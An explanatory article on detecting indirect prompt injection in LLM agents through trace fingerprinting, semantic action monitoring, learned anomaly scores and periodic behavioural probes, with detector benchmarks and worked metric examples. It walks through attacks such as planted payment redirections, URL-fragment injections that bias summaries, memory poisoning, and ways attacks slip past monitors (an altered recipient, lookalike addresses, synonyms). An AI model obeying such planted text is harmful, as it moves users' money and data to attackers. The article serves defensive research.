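# Prompt Fingerprinting and Semantic Monitoring: Detecting Hidden Instructions in LLM Agents

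## What is a hidden instruction, and where can it be detected?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM). An attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, and the software then does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. The term dates from 2022. The attack matters more now because many LLMs work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail, a browser or file access. A chatbot that follows an injected instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent can also act on it, for example by sending money.

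A hidden instruction, or injection, is text that someone plants in content an agent reads so that the agent will do something its user did not ask for. It may be white text on a white page, text inside an image, or an ordinary sentence far down a document that nobody reads to the end. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks and counted 27 that worked on making the text hard to notice. Detectors try to catch such text, or its effects, at several points in the agent's work, which are easiest to see by following one task from start to end.

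### One task, from request to payment

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents under attack, includes a simple banking task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. A system prompt comes before this request, where the developer describes the agent's job and lists its tools.

The model's first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here, one that opens files) and gives its arguments (here, the name of the file). Ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the result, the contents of the bill, to the end of the model's existing text. The model then processes all of that text again and produces its next call, a payment with a payee and an amount. Once the payment has gone through, the model writes a closing message to the user and the loop ends. The agent's trace is the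 ordered record of the calls, their arguments and what the tools returned. Some researchers, such as Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) in *DriftNet*, also include the agent's stated reasoning at each step.

Suppose an attacker wrote the bill or added a line to it. In one of AgentDojo's banking cases, the attacker's goal is to move as much of the user's money as possible to another account. The planted line arrives in the returned text, after the request and before the payment. Whether anything goes wrong depends on the agent's next calls. It may pay the bill and ignore the line, pay the attacker instead, or do both. If it does both, the user sees that the bill is paid and has little reason to look further.

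### Why a model can take data for an instruction

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The system prompt, the user's request and the contents of the bill reach it as a single sequence, with markers between the parts. The user trusts these sources to very different degrees, but Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the same layers of the model process all of them, and that the architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data.

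Older software had a similar problem and solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and got databases to run them. Parameterised queries fixed this by putting the visitor's text in a separate slot, whose contents the database never executes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs have no such slot and that a complete fix may never come. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks. The banking agent fits this description well because it has access to the account that the attacker lacks.

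Developers train models to give text tagged as the user's more authority than text tagged as a tool's output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these tags affect the model's internal activations. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read those activations, on neutral web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the tags' effects. They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The probes gave the model's own reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the user's tags. The style of the text outweighed its label, a pattern that Ye and colleagues also found in other models. On their account, a line in a bill that is written like a request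 from the user gains some of the user's authority because of its style.

This explains why confusion is possible, but planted instructions do not always work, which accounts for most of the difficulty in judging detectors.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and types something meant to override the developer's rules, for instance to extract a confidential system prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker writes something that the system will later read, and may have no access to the system itself. In David C's example, a recruiter has an LLM score job applications, and an applicant hides a line in a CV asking for approval. The user, here the recruiter, is the victim and has done nothing unusual. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 20 dealt with indirect injection and 17 with direct. Hidden instructions, as defined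 above, are indirect injections.

In March 2026, Microsoft described a scenario on its security blog in which a finance analyst gets an email with a link to an article on a trusted news site. The page is clean, but the link contains an instruction after the "#" sign to give the article a strongly negative slant. Browsers handle this part of the address locally and never send it to the site's server. When the analyst asks an AI tool to summarise the article, the tool puts the full address into its prompt and produces a biased summary that looks like any other. The tool executes no code and sends no data anywhere, so any harm comes from relying on the misleading summary in financial work.

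Microsoft's analyst example is hypothetical, but Simonovich (2025), working for the security company Cato Networks, tested the same technique on commercial products in *HashJack*, using demonstration sites. It worked to varying degrees on Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome, and failed on Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas. The consequences were worse on Comet, which can take actions as well as answer questions. It sent details of the user's account to an attacker's address in the background. Microsoft reported a fix in October 2025, and Perplexity finished its own in November. Google classed the behaviour as intended and had not changed it when Simonovich published.

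### Presence and success are different events

Gupta and Tembey distinguish injection presence, which means that the content holds a hidden instruction, from attack success, which means that the agent obeys it. They gave two open-weight models 2,000 injected texts each, including some that they had strengthened after a first attempt failed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B obeyed the instruction in 800 texts and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it in 569. Quoting the planted text, translating it or warning about it did not count as obeying. The attack therefore failed in well over half the cases, even though the instruction was present. The two events also leave partly different signals inside the model.

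It is also not always clear whether an attack has succeeded. Pinjari and Saint-Germain distinguish agents that obey for a step or two and then return to the user's task from agents that carry on normally for a while and obey later. AgentDojo, the source of the banking task, simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. After each run, a fixed function checks the state of the simulation to see whether the attacker's goal has been achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The 2024 version pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) used to test a training-based defence, has 949, so scores from different papers are not always based on the same cases.

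AgentDojo's official check counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's whole goal. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line, which fails the check even though the money has gone. The paper therefore uses a looser label that also counts partial compliance. The attacks supplied with AgentDojo are also fixed texts, and Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoDojo* that a defence can score well by reacting to the texts' surface features.

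### Where a detector can look

The earliest place to detect a hidden instruction is the bill itself, which a detector can scan when the file tool returns it, before the model reads it. The operator can then remove the instruction before it does any harm. But the detector has to judge the text without knowing what the agent will do with it, and ordinary bills are full of payment instructions.

After the model has processed the bill but before it writes anything, its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to the next token, may already show signs of a hidden instruction. Reading them requires access to the model's internals, which an operator running an open-weight model has and a customer using a closed model over the internet normally does not.

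The next place to detect a hidden instruction is the proposed action, when the model has produced a call to the payment tool but the surrounding software can still refuse to run it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes AlignmentCheck, a monitor that gives a second language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far. The second model judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It receives the names of the tools and their arguments but none of the returned text. This protects it from the planted line but also hides the bill, which contains the correct account number in the banking task. The monitor will therefore have difficulty telling the electricity company's account from a thief's.

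The finished trace is the last place to detect a hidden instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's detector uses recorded traces, along with some background on the user and the user's contacts. This kind of detector can be used with any agent whose tool calls are logged, including agents that run on closed models. If it is used only after the agent has acted, it cannot stop an action such as a payment, but it can help an operator work out where the instruction came in and which steps to reverse.

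The useful detection points depend on what the attack does. Microsoft's summariser makes no payments and sends no mail, so a monitor that checks tool calls has almost nothing to check. The only evidence is in the incoming text, the model's internal state and the wording of the summary. A network detector would also miss the planted text, because it comes after the "#" in the link and the browser never sends that part.

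Many defences work without detecting hidden instructions. Ma and colleagues describe some that rearrange the prompt to help the model tell data from instructions, and others that restrict what the agent may do. Both kinds can be used alongside a detector. David C advises developers to prioritise limiting the system's actions over trying to keep malicious content away from the model.

### Prompt fingerprinting and semantic monitoring

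"Prompt fingerprinting" has no settled meaning. Here it means recording a profile of an agent's typical responses to expected prompts, called a fingerprint, so that software can flag departures from it. The banking agent's fingerprint might show that a request to pay a bill leads to one file read and one payment, so a run with two payments would stand out. *TraceAegis* (2025) similarly derives patterns of normal behaviour from an agent's logs and looks for anomalies. David C gives operators similar advice, which is to know what normal operation looks like and to log enough of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use to notice deviations. The approach needs no examples of attacks, but it can also flag unusual requests from honest users.

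Semantic monitoring judges content or actions by their meaning. A content scanner checks external content for malicious instructions, usually before the agent acts on it. An action monitor, such as AlignmentCheck, compares the agent's actions with the user's request. Neither needs a history of the agent's normal behavior. If the banking agent made a second payment, a fingerprint would flag it because it is rare, and an action monitor would flag it because the user asked for only one. If a user asked for two payments for the first time, the fingerprint would still flag the second payment, but the action monitor would not.

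A search for "LLM fingerprinting" mostly returns work on identifying which model is running, which is a different problem from detecting hidden instructions. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) defines fingerprinting as extracting or verifying a signature that identifies a specific model. *LLMmap* (2024), an early method, sends a set of chosen questions to an application and uses a classifier to identify the model version from the answers. *AdaptPrint* adapts its questions to the service being tested, and it picked the right model out of 27 candidates 80.6% of the time. Customers have good reason to want such checks, because *One Token Is Enough* (2026) measured 165 models sold through a large reseller and found that a flagship product under a proprietary brand had an output distribution indistinguishable from that of an open-weight Qwen model.

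Later papers apply the word "fingerprinting" to still more tasks. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) uses typing, scrolling and mouse movement to tell seven AI browsing agents from one another and from human visitors to a website. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) is about identifying the model behind an attacking agent and the software around that model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has the most confusing title of the three, because it uses injection to measure models rather than attack them. It crafts prompts that bring out a model's peculiar preferences between words, then checks whether a second model shares those preferences and so probably derives from the first.

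None of this reveals a hijacking, because a hijacked agent still runs on the same model. A test of the model's identity should give the same result whether the agent has just paid the electricity company or the thief.

### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 sessions of the banking agent, 100 of which contain a hidden instruction. The counts here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

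| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacked sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 real attacks and 900 harmless cases, and flags 90 of the attacks and 45 of the harmless cases. Its recall, the share of real attacks it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 90 out of 135, or about 67%. As attacks become rarer, precision falls even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so a larger share of the alerts that someone has to answer are false.

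A detector's false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless examples the test set includes. A hard negative is a harmless example that looks like an attack, such as a real supplier's notice asking for payments to go to a new bank account. A test set with few hard negatives makes the false-positive rate look lower than it is.

Most detectors produce a score and leave the operator to choose a threshold above which the score raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks and flags more harmless sessions. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case:

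AUROC = P(score of attack > score of harmless case) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

If a detector gives three attacks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless cases scores of 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one attack and one harmless case. The attack scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use, so a detector with a high AUROC may still miss many attacks at a threshold where false alarms are tolerable.

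All these measures also depend on what the tester counts as an attack. The table counts every session that contains an injected instruction. Suppose the agent obeyed the instruction in only 40 of the 100 attacked sessions, and the detector flagged 36 of those 40. If the tester counts only successful attacks, recall is still 90%, but the 54 flagged sessions in which the agent resisted become false alarms, along with the original 45. The false-positive rate rises from 5% to just over 10% (99 out of 960), and precision falls from 67% to 27% (36 out of 135), even though the alerts are the same. Pinjari and Saint-Germain score their detector in this stricter way. For a content scanner, which is meant to find planted text, an alert on an instruction that the agent ignored is correct.

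## How is an agent's normal behaviour profiled, and what counts as a departure?

One early way to detect an injection was to check whether the model's reply was a valid answer to its assigned task. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lists this as response-based detection. For example, if an application asks a model to label social media posts as spam or not spam and the model returns a summary of a long document, software can flag the reply without needing examples of attacks.

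The check fails when the attacker wants a valid answer, as when a spammer wants the label "not spam", which is one of the two replies the software expects. Liu and colleagues tested ten defences, five of them detectors, on ten models and seven tasks, and found none sufficient. One detector worked well in some cases but missed many attacks in others. The other four missed a large share of the compromised inputs, flagged many clean ones, or both.

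An agent leaves a trace as well as a reply, which gives a detector more evidence than the reply alone. By comparing a new run with a fingerprint of earlier traces, the detector can check whether the run is usual, in addition to whether its final reply is valid.

### Building and scoring a fingerprint

Suppose a mail agent's users often ask it to summarise the inbox. (The agent and its numbers are illustrative.) The operator first chooses prompts to profile, which should be requests the agent will really get, in several wordings and with different inboxes. The operator then runs them 200 times in total, in a setting where no outsider can have planted an instruction.

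For each run, software records which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments, along with the length and meaning of the reply. It records meaning using an embedding model, which turns the reply into a list of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The fingerprint can then include the region where the agent's replies usually fall.

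For the tool calls, the fingerprint can be a simple table of counts:

| Pattern of tool calls | Runs out of 200 | Score of a new run (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| List inbox, open messages | 148 | 0.5 |
| Search inbox, open messages | 41 | 2.3 |
| List inbox, open messages, check calendar | 11 | 4.1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 7.7 |

The last column gives each pattern's distance from normal. Many distances would do. This one is the surprisal, which grows as a pattern gets rarer:

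score = −log₂ [(runs with this pattern + 1) / (all runs + number of patterns)]

Without the added 1, a pattern that had never occurred would get an infinite score. None of the 200 runs sent mail, so a run that lists the inbox, opens the messages and then sends mail falls under "anything else" and scores log₂(204), or about 7.7.

The operator still has to choose a threshold. At 5 bits, only runs outside the three known patterns raise an alert. At 4 bits, the runs that check the calendar raise one too, which would have caused 11 false alarms in the 200 harmless runs. Operators commonly pick a tolerable false-positive rate, say 1%, and set the threshold at the score that 99% of harmless runs stay below.

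A departure is only a reason to investigate, because an honest run that opens an attachment for the first time gets the same 7.7 bits as the run that sent mail. Seeing no sent messages in 200 runs also doesn't prove that honest runs never send one. If 1% of honest runs did, the chance of seeing none in 200 runs would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

### How randomness widens the profile

Language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by the probabilities they compute, so the same request can lead to different tool calls. These differences build on each other, because an agent that searches the inbox instead of listing it has different results to work from in its next call.

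An agent's behaviour also varies with the wording of a request. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, generated 757 tasks for seven agents and 3,734 rewordings of those tasks. The agents handled reworded requests slightly differently, for example by looking up different information on the way to the same goal. To compare versions of their detector, Sequeira and Iqbal replayed recorded traces through it, because fresh runs would have differed every time and made the versions harder to compare.

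This variation makes the detector less sensitive. Suppose the mail agent's summaries average 150 words with a standard deviation of 20, and the operator flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average. A summary of 230 words, 80 of them written at an attacker's request, is four standard deviations out and raises an alert. If the standard deviation is 50, the same summary is only 1.6 standard deviations out and passes. The operator could tighten the threshold, but then more normal summaries would raise alerts.

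Some of the spread comes from profiling different kinds of work together, and splitting the profile reduces it. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stores normal behaviour as 150 clusters and measures how far a new run lies from the nearest one. Replacing the clusters with a single reference point cut recall by about a third and hardly changed the false-positive rate. An average over very different kinds of normal run can be far from all of them, so an attack that falls between them can pass as normal.

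### The order of the calls

The table above compares whole sequences, which works for short tasks. In longer tasks, almost every sequence is new in some way, so detectors compare parts of each sequence instead.

Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, adapts a method from intrusion detection on ordinary computers. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues showed that short sequences of system calls characterise the normal behaviour of a Unix program, and that departures from them point to an exploit. Dang's system, Praetor, applies this to tool calls. It takes a set of harmless traces and treats each call, together with up to three calls before it, as a state. It then records which states follow which, and drops states with fewer than three recorded exits because they are too rare to be reliable. The remaining states and the permitted transitions between them form a finite automaton.

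When the agent runs, a gateway between it and its tools tracks the current state and blocks any call the map does not allow from there. In Dang's example, a customer-service agent reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. A hidden instruction in the ticket tells it to send an email straight away. The agent has permission to use the mail tool, but no harmless trace went directly from reading to sending, so the gateway blocks the call.

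Dang found that storing more earlier calls in each state stops more attacks but also makes more harmless tasks fail. The test attacks opened with three harmless calls and ended with a malicious one. Every attack succeeded when each state stored one earlier call, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. Praetor caused 2% of harmless tasks to fail with three stored calls, 3.2% with four, and 7.1% with five, because long histories divide the traces into so many rare states that legitimate moves get dropped. The zero success rate for attacks is less impressive than it looks, since Dang built them around a final move that the map did not contain.

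Praetor permits an alternative order of tool calls only if it has already observed that order. *TraceAegis* tries to identify which differences in order matter. One of its test agents, which directs patients to hospital departments, looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then consults the departments. For someone with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels, puts tools that occur in either order on the same level, and divides each trace into short units that run down the levels. Swapping the two departments therefore fits the structure, but calling orthopaedics before the keyword lookup breaks it.

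With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B reading the traces, removing the levels cut TraceAegis's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.95 to 0.50. Without the levels, TraceAegis extracted rules that mixed visits to different departments into one pattern.

A red team at a technology company also tested TraceAegis by attacking an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a payload hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the check that the report was supposed to describe. Every tool involved was a normal part of the workflow, and nothing in the text looked overtly malicious. TraceAegis flagged 132 of the 140 traces in which the red team had disturbed the sequence of steps.

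### When only the recipient has changed

Suppose the mail agent has a second regular task: every Monday, it reads a spreadsheet and sends the sales figures to the team. In all 200 profiled runs, it opened the spreadsheet and sent one message. Someone then plants an instruction in the spreadsheet to send the figures to an outside address instead. The agent follows the instruction, but it still opens the spreadsheet and sends one message, so a fingerprint of tool names gives this run the best possible score, even if it accounts for their order.

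A fingerprint that includes arguments can catch it. If all 200 messages went to the same internal address, a message to any other address is as unusual as sending any message was in the inbox task.

Praetor stores such limits for every permitted move. For a number, it records the smallest and largest values seen and widens the range by 5% at each end. For a category, it accepts only values it has seen. For free text, it embeds the recorded examples, finds their centre and accepts a new text if it is no further from the centre than the furthest example, plus a small margin. To test how much these argument checks add, Dang made 1,000 sequences by joining data-stealing steps onto harmless openings. Only 14 followed a permitted path, and the checks stopped all 14.

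Closeness in meaning is a poor test for some arguments, though. When Dang replaced words in malicious arguments with synonyms, 18% of the variants got through. Praetor therefore requires an exact match for arguments on a list of sensitive ones, such as file paths. With a complete list, only 0.4% got through, but someone has to write the list and keep it up to date. Recipient addresses also belong on such a list, because an attacker can register an address that looks almost identical to a colleague's, and only an exact comparison is sure to tell them apart.

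TraceAegis checks whether the arguments in an agent's calls are consistent with each other. It collects runs with the same sequence of calls and has a language model summarise the conditions behind them, for instance that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department breaks this rule, even if the order of calls is familiar. On TraceAegis's own benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, it caught 148 of the hospital agent's 150 traces of this kind and 141 of the 150 with an abnormal order, with a precision of 97%. The same model without the profile caught 113 and 120. On the benchmark's other agent, which files purchase requests, recall was 93% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 71% with the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

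Dang tested Praetor on *Agent Security Bench*, a collection of simulated agents and attacks. In three settings with structured workflows, indirect injections succeeded 78% of the time without a defence and 4% with Praetor. Across all five kinds of attack, the average success rate with Praetor was 2.2%. It rose to 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research assistant. Their work varies more, so their profiles have to allow more. In the structured customer-service setting, 42% of the blocked data-theft attempts needed a tool that the agent never used in normal work, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped them.

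### Where an argument came from

Checking recipients against a list of known addresses would also flag legitimate requests. If the user asks the agent to send this week's figures to a new colleague, the colleague's address is as unfamiliar as the attacker's. The difference is that the user supplied the colleague's address, whereas the attacker's came from the spreadsheet.

Sequeira and Iqbal build their detector on this difference. They add instructions that require the agent to state a source for every argument: the user's request, a trusted tool such as the contact list, or an untrusted one such as incoming mail. An attacker may be influencing the agent, so the detector also searches the untrusted text for the argument's value. If the agent attributes an address to the user but the same address appears in an incoming email, the detector counts the mismatch against the call.

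A classifier then uses these sources and the order of calls to allow the action, block it or pass it on for further checks. Its training data include labelled attacks, so it relies on more than a profile of normal behaviour. The system checks doubtful calls against a list of recipients, accounts and similar values from earlier harmless runs. If a call is still in doubt, a language model compares it with the user's request.

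On Sequeira and Iqbal's own benchmark of 5,380 traces, the full system blocked 96.8% of successful attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. Only 3.1% of decisions needed the language model. On the original tasks of AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, the system blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. The GitHub and shopping agents did worst, with 6% to 8% of harmless runs blocked, because their legitimate tasks often use values from untrusted pages, such as the product details a shopping agent has to take from listings.

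The bill-paying task from AgentDojo is hard for the same reason. The account number is new and comes from an untrusted file, so detection depends entirely on the language model, which looks for signs that the number came from a passage giving orders rather than from the ordinary contents of a bill. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that this will not reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one and contains the attacker's account number. The user authorised a payment to whatever account the bill named, and neither the agent's history nor the source of the argument shows that the bill is false.

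Their system also doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent says, such as a slanted summary. Profiling the agent's replies could in principle catch some of these, but summaries of different articles vary so much in content that a biased one would have to be very odd to stand out.

### Learning the distance from data

With tables and lists, someone has to decide in advance which features count. Neural networks can learn a measure of normality from the traces, but their scores are harder to explain to whoever has to respond to the alert.

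The simplest method, which averages the embeddings of every step in a run and looks for outliers, works badly because one bad step among several good ones barely moves the average. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested methods of this type, and none got an F1 score above 0.69. It then trained a two-part network on 5,752 good runs. One part learns to place a task and its matching plan close together, so that a sound plan for the wrong task scores badly. The other reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct them, which is harder when the sequence is jumbled. Matching alone gave an F1 score of 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75, and the two together 0.92.

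Those scores measure how well Trajectory Guard detects faulty plans, not attacks. To make the test cases, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good plans, such as closing the music app halfway through a request for new releases. A hijacked agent may not make such mistakes. Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a separate security benchmark, but that set had no harmless runs, so its false-positive rate there is unknown. Its F1 fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of eleven or more, because the same 128 numbers have to represent more steps.

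Skynet, the system with 150 clusters, represents a run as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose links show order, delegation between agents and the flow of data. One network encodes what the steps were and another how they connect. For training, Zhang and colleagues take each normal run and make a harmless variant, for instance by swapping two independent steps. They also make variants with one small fault, such as a result that comes from the wrong source or a loop of retries that goes on too long. The networks learn to put the harmless variant near the original and the faulty ones far away. No real attack enters the training, although the designers' idea of what attacks disturb does. The score of a new run is its squared distance to the nearest cluster centre:

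S(G) = min over k of ‖z(G) − cₖ‖²

Here z(G) is the point that the networks assign to the run G, and c₁ to c₁₅₀ are the centres. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using only the scores of normal runs. On 562 held-out normal runs, it produced five false alarms (0.89%).

They retrained other detectors, including TraceAegis and Guardian, on the same normal runs. Guardian is an earlier system that also analyses whole traces. The anomalies came from three public collections: Agent-SafetyBench, which has unsafe behaviour; AgentErrorBench, which has ordinary mistakes with no attacker; and ATBench, which has a broad mixture.

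| Detector | Recall, Agent-SafetyBench | Recall, AgentErrorBench | Recall, ATBench | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skynet | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 0.89% |
| TraceAegis | 96.4% | 94.5% | 34.6% | 3.38% |
| Guardian | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 0.18% |

The perfect scores deserve some suspicion because all the normal runs came from one dataset of simulated household, science and shopping tasks, while the anomalies came from elsewhere. A detector can do well on such a test partly by telling the datasets apart. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* notes that Skynet's test has this problem, and that Praetor's does too, since its harmless traces and attacks came from different benchmarks. A fairer test would take normal and anomalous runs from the same agent doing the same kind of work.

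Even under these favourable conditions, Skynet's recall on ATBench dropped for indirect injection. Zhang and colleagues explain that these runs most closely resemble normal ones, and they recommend also checking the content. This fits the example of the changed recipient, since an attack that needs to alter only one value in an ordinary workflow barely changes the shape of the run.

### Periodic probes and lasting changes

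All these detectors score the agent's real work, but an operator can also send the same test prompts at regular intervals and look for changes in the replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to model endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model over the internet. A provider can alter the model behind an endpoint, compress its weights or change the software that runs it, and the usual measures of speed and availability may not change.

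Their system, Stability Monitor, samples many replies to each prompt in a fixed set and compares the new batch with an older one. The comparison has to allow for randomness, since two batches from an unchanged model will never be identical. The energy distance does this by subtracting the normal spread within each batch from the spread between them:

energy distance = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

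X and X′ are random replies from the old batch, and Y and Y′ are random replies from the new one, all represented as points. E is the average. If both batches follow the same distribution, the expected distance is zero. Stability Monitor adds up the distances over all prompts.

Stability Monitor runs a permutation test to judge whether the total distance is larger than chance would produce. It mixes the two batches, deals the replies at random into two new groups and recomputes the distance, repeating this many times. If only 1% of the random groupings give a distance as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Stability Monitor accumulates this evidence over successive rounds before it declares a change.

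In controlled tests, it detected changes in model family, model version, serving software, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and settings that affect behaviour. Leshin and colleagues also monitored the same model at several providers and found large differences in stability, both between providers and within a single provider's service.

Whether such probes can reveal an injection depends on where the injected text is. An agent's behaviour in a session depends on the model, the system prompt, any stored memory and whatever the agent has read since the session began. A hidden instruction in a bill is part of what the agent has read, so it disappears when the session ends unless the agent has saved it somewhere. If the agent has not saved it, replies to a probe in a new session follow the same distribution as before the attack, and more prompts or samples would not help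 to detect it.

Poisoned memory, by contrast, may change an agent's replies to the probes. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and a hidden instruction may get an agent to save a note that the attacker wrote. If the agent loads that note every time it starts, the note will also be loaded when the probes run. An altered system prompt or a tampered configuration file may shift the replies in the same way. This is an argument from how the probes work. The controlled tests of Stability Monitor covered changes to the model and the way it runs, so they do not show how well it would find a poisoned note.

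To find a malicious note in a user's memory, the operator would have to probe the whole agent with that memory loaded, because probing the bare model endpoint would miss the note. The prompts would also have to relate to the note's subject, since a note about invoices may have no effect on a question about the calendar. If the note changed the agent's behaviour in only 2% of relevant runs, 50 relevant probes would have a 64% chance of producing at least one altered reply. The attack could continue unnoticed until the next round of probes.

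Another reason a probe that finds no change is weak evidence of safety is that unchanged replies to 30 prompts do not show what the agent would do with others. Similarly, *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a paper on checking the identity of the model inside a coding agent, points out that matching behaviour does not establish that two models have the same weights.

### When to rebuild the profile

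A fingerprint describes one combination of model, system prompt and tools. A new model may reach the same goal through different calls, and an edited system prompt may make the agent ask for confirmation where it used to go ahead. Either change can make legitimate runs look like departures. Operators can profile the agent again before releasing their own changes. A provider's unannounced changes are harder to notice, but periodic probes can help detect them. If Stability Monitor reports a shift in the endpoint, the operator can check the fingerprint before it produces many false alarms.

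Dang tested Praetor with an outdated profile by replacing a random 20% of the agent's tools. The share of harmless tasks that Praetor caused to fail rose from 2% to 24%. A person then updated the profile by reviewing and approving 350 new sequences, which Dang estimates as 8.75 hours of work, and the failure rate fell to 3.8%. Changes in how users phrase their requests had a much smaller effect. When Dang paraphrased up to half of the test traces, at most 4.2% of harmless tasks failed.

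A new profile raises some false alarms because it contains too few traces. Increasing the number of harmless traces from 500 to 5,000 cut Praetor's failure rate on harmless tasks from 2% to 0.2%, and attacks still succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Dang advises operators to collect 5,000 traces before letting the system block anything.

Parts of the detector can also go out of date. Praetor's limits on free text depend on a specific embedding model, and a different version would give the same sentences different embeddings. An operator who switches versions has to embed all the old examples again, even if the agent has not changed.

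Praetor's update procedure adds approved behaviour and keeps the rest of the map. TraceAegis likewise treats every relation it finds between tools as permanent. Such updates take little work, but the profile only grows. If the company stops letting the mail agent send files to an outside accountant, the old fingerprint will still treat those messages as normal until someone removes them or rebuilds it from recent traces. Recent traces from live use may contain attacks that nobody noticed, and an attacker who knows about the rebuild could plant examples for it. Dang therefore recommends making the profile in an isolated test environment with prompts the operator has chosen, although it will then contain only the requests the operator thought of.

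## Can the record of an agent's actions show that it was hijacked?

A fingerprint describes one agent's normal behaviour, so each operator has to record one and keep it up to date. Two other methods don't need this record. Researchers can train a classifier on many hijacked and normal traces, hoping that hijackings look alike across agents, or they can ask a language model whether each action in a trace serves the user's request.

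### A collection of labelled hijackings

Such a classifier needs thousands of training traces, with labels that show which steps went wrong. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) released 12,536 traces with all 71,024 steps labeled. To their knowledge, it is the first public collection of its kind. The traces show agents handling email, bank accounts, web pages, code and medical records, but none of these agents actually ran. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B generated every trace, including the agent's reasoning and the tools' replies.

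| Kind of trace | Number | What happens |
|---|---:|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | The agent completes an ordinary task |
| Attacked | 5,536 | The agent obeys a hidden instruction for at least one step |
| Resisted | 1,500 | The agent reads a hidden instruction and refuses it |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | Legitimate content looks like an attack |

In 3,136 of the attacked traces, every step after the planted text serves the attacker. Another 1,500 are partial hijackings, in which the agent soon returns to the user's task. In 900 delayed hijackings, the agent takes a single action for the attacker some steps after the planted text.

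In one attacked trace, a bank customer asks to apply for a loan and check the fees. The reply to the fee lookup includes an invented policy that names an outside address, and the agent adds that address as a beneficiary. Similar language appears in one of the hard negatives, which are harmless traces that resemble attacks. A user wants a summary of an email thread in which someone asks for a document to be sent to an audit address for approval, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. But the audit address belongs to the user's own company, and the summary goes only to colleagues. The wording alone doesn't separate these cases, so each trace includes the user's organisation and a short contact list.

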